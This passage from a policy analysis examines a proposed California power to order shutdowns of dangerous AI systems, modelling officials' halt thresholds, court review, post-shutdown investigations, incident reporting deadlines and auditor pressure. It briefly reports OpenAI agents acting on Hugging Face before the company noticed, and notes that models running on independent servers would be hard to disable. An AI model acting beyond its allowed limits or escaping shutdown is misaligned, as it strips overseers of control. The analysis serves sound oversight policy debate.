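Without the partial measure, the official would order a full shutdown when the risk is above 20%. The partial measure helps when the risk is between 14% and 20%, because the official would otherwise do nothing. Between 20% and 38% it does harm, because the official uses it in place of a full shutdown even though it fails one time in five. The legal test requires a measure sufficient to remove the threat, but in an emergency nobody may know which measure is sufficient.

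A halt order could take effect immediately and stay in force while the company challenged it in court, unless a judge suspended it. This suits a fast-moving danger, and it would correct some false alarms sooner. If that halved the blame for a false alarm, the official's threshold for ordering a halt would fall from 20% to about 11%. Krikorian complained that in June the government had no stated threshold, written reasons, or independent check, and court review would supply part of what he wanted.

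A judge's decision could also increase the blame, because overturning the order would give critics an official finding against the person who signed it. Denmark's agriculture minister lost his job after admitting that the mink cull lacked a legal basis. A judge who suspends an order takes on some of the responsibility if the danger proves real, so judges might hesitate to do so while the danger was fresh. That would protect the official but keep an order based on a false alarm in force for longer.

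**An investigation after every shutdown.** The state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each order, identify lessons and update its guidance. A careful investigation could show that a halt had been necessary, which is otherwise difficult to prove. In the running example, the official's threshold would be 25% if the public never recognised a justified halt, and an investigation that always established the truth would lower it to 20%.

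The prospect of an investigation might still discourage officials from halting. Even a correct order to halt would bring months of questions, lawyers and published emails. If that added 0.5 to the blame for any halt, the threshold would rise from 20% to 30%, which would outweigh the gain from recognising justified halts. The proposal is meant to produce lessons, not punishment, so the real effect may be smaller, but officials cannot control how newspapers use the findings.

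The larger problem is that nothing comparable seems to follow a decision to let a system run. Lawmakers could require the state to investigate a sample of serious warnings that did not lead to a shutdown, including cases where nothing went wrong. The proposal would already produce many such warnings, because it would require companies to report most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Reviewing both kinds of decision would make it harder for officials to avoid blame by doing nothing.

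Faster reporting helps only if companies notice the danger. The agents' recorded activity at Hugging Face ended on July 13, eight days before OpenAI announced that it was responsible. A 48-hour reporting deadline starting when OpenAI discovered what its agents had done would have come too late to stop them. The report also concedes that the state would struggle to disable models already running on independent servers elsewhere.

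Independent auditors might notice more, but Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing organisation METR, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them. The proposal suggests that the state could assign auditors to companies instead, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). This would reduce the kind of pressure that Thiokol's managers felt before the Challenger launch.

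Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law. Newsom can take credit for proposing the power, and he will leave office without having to use it.
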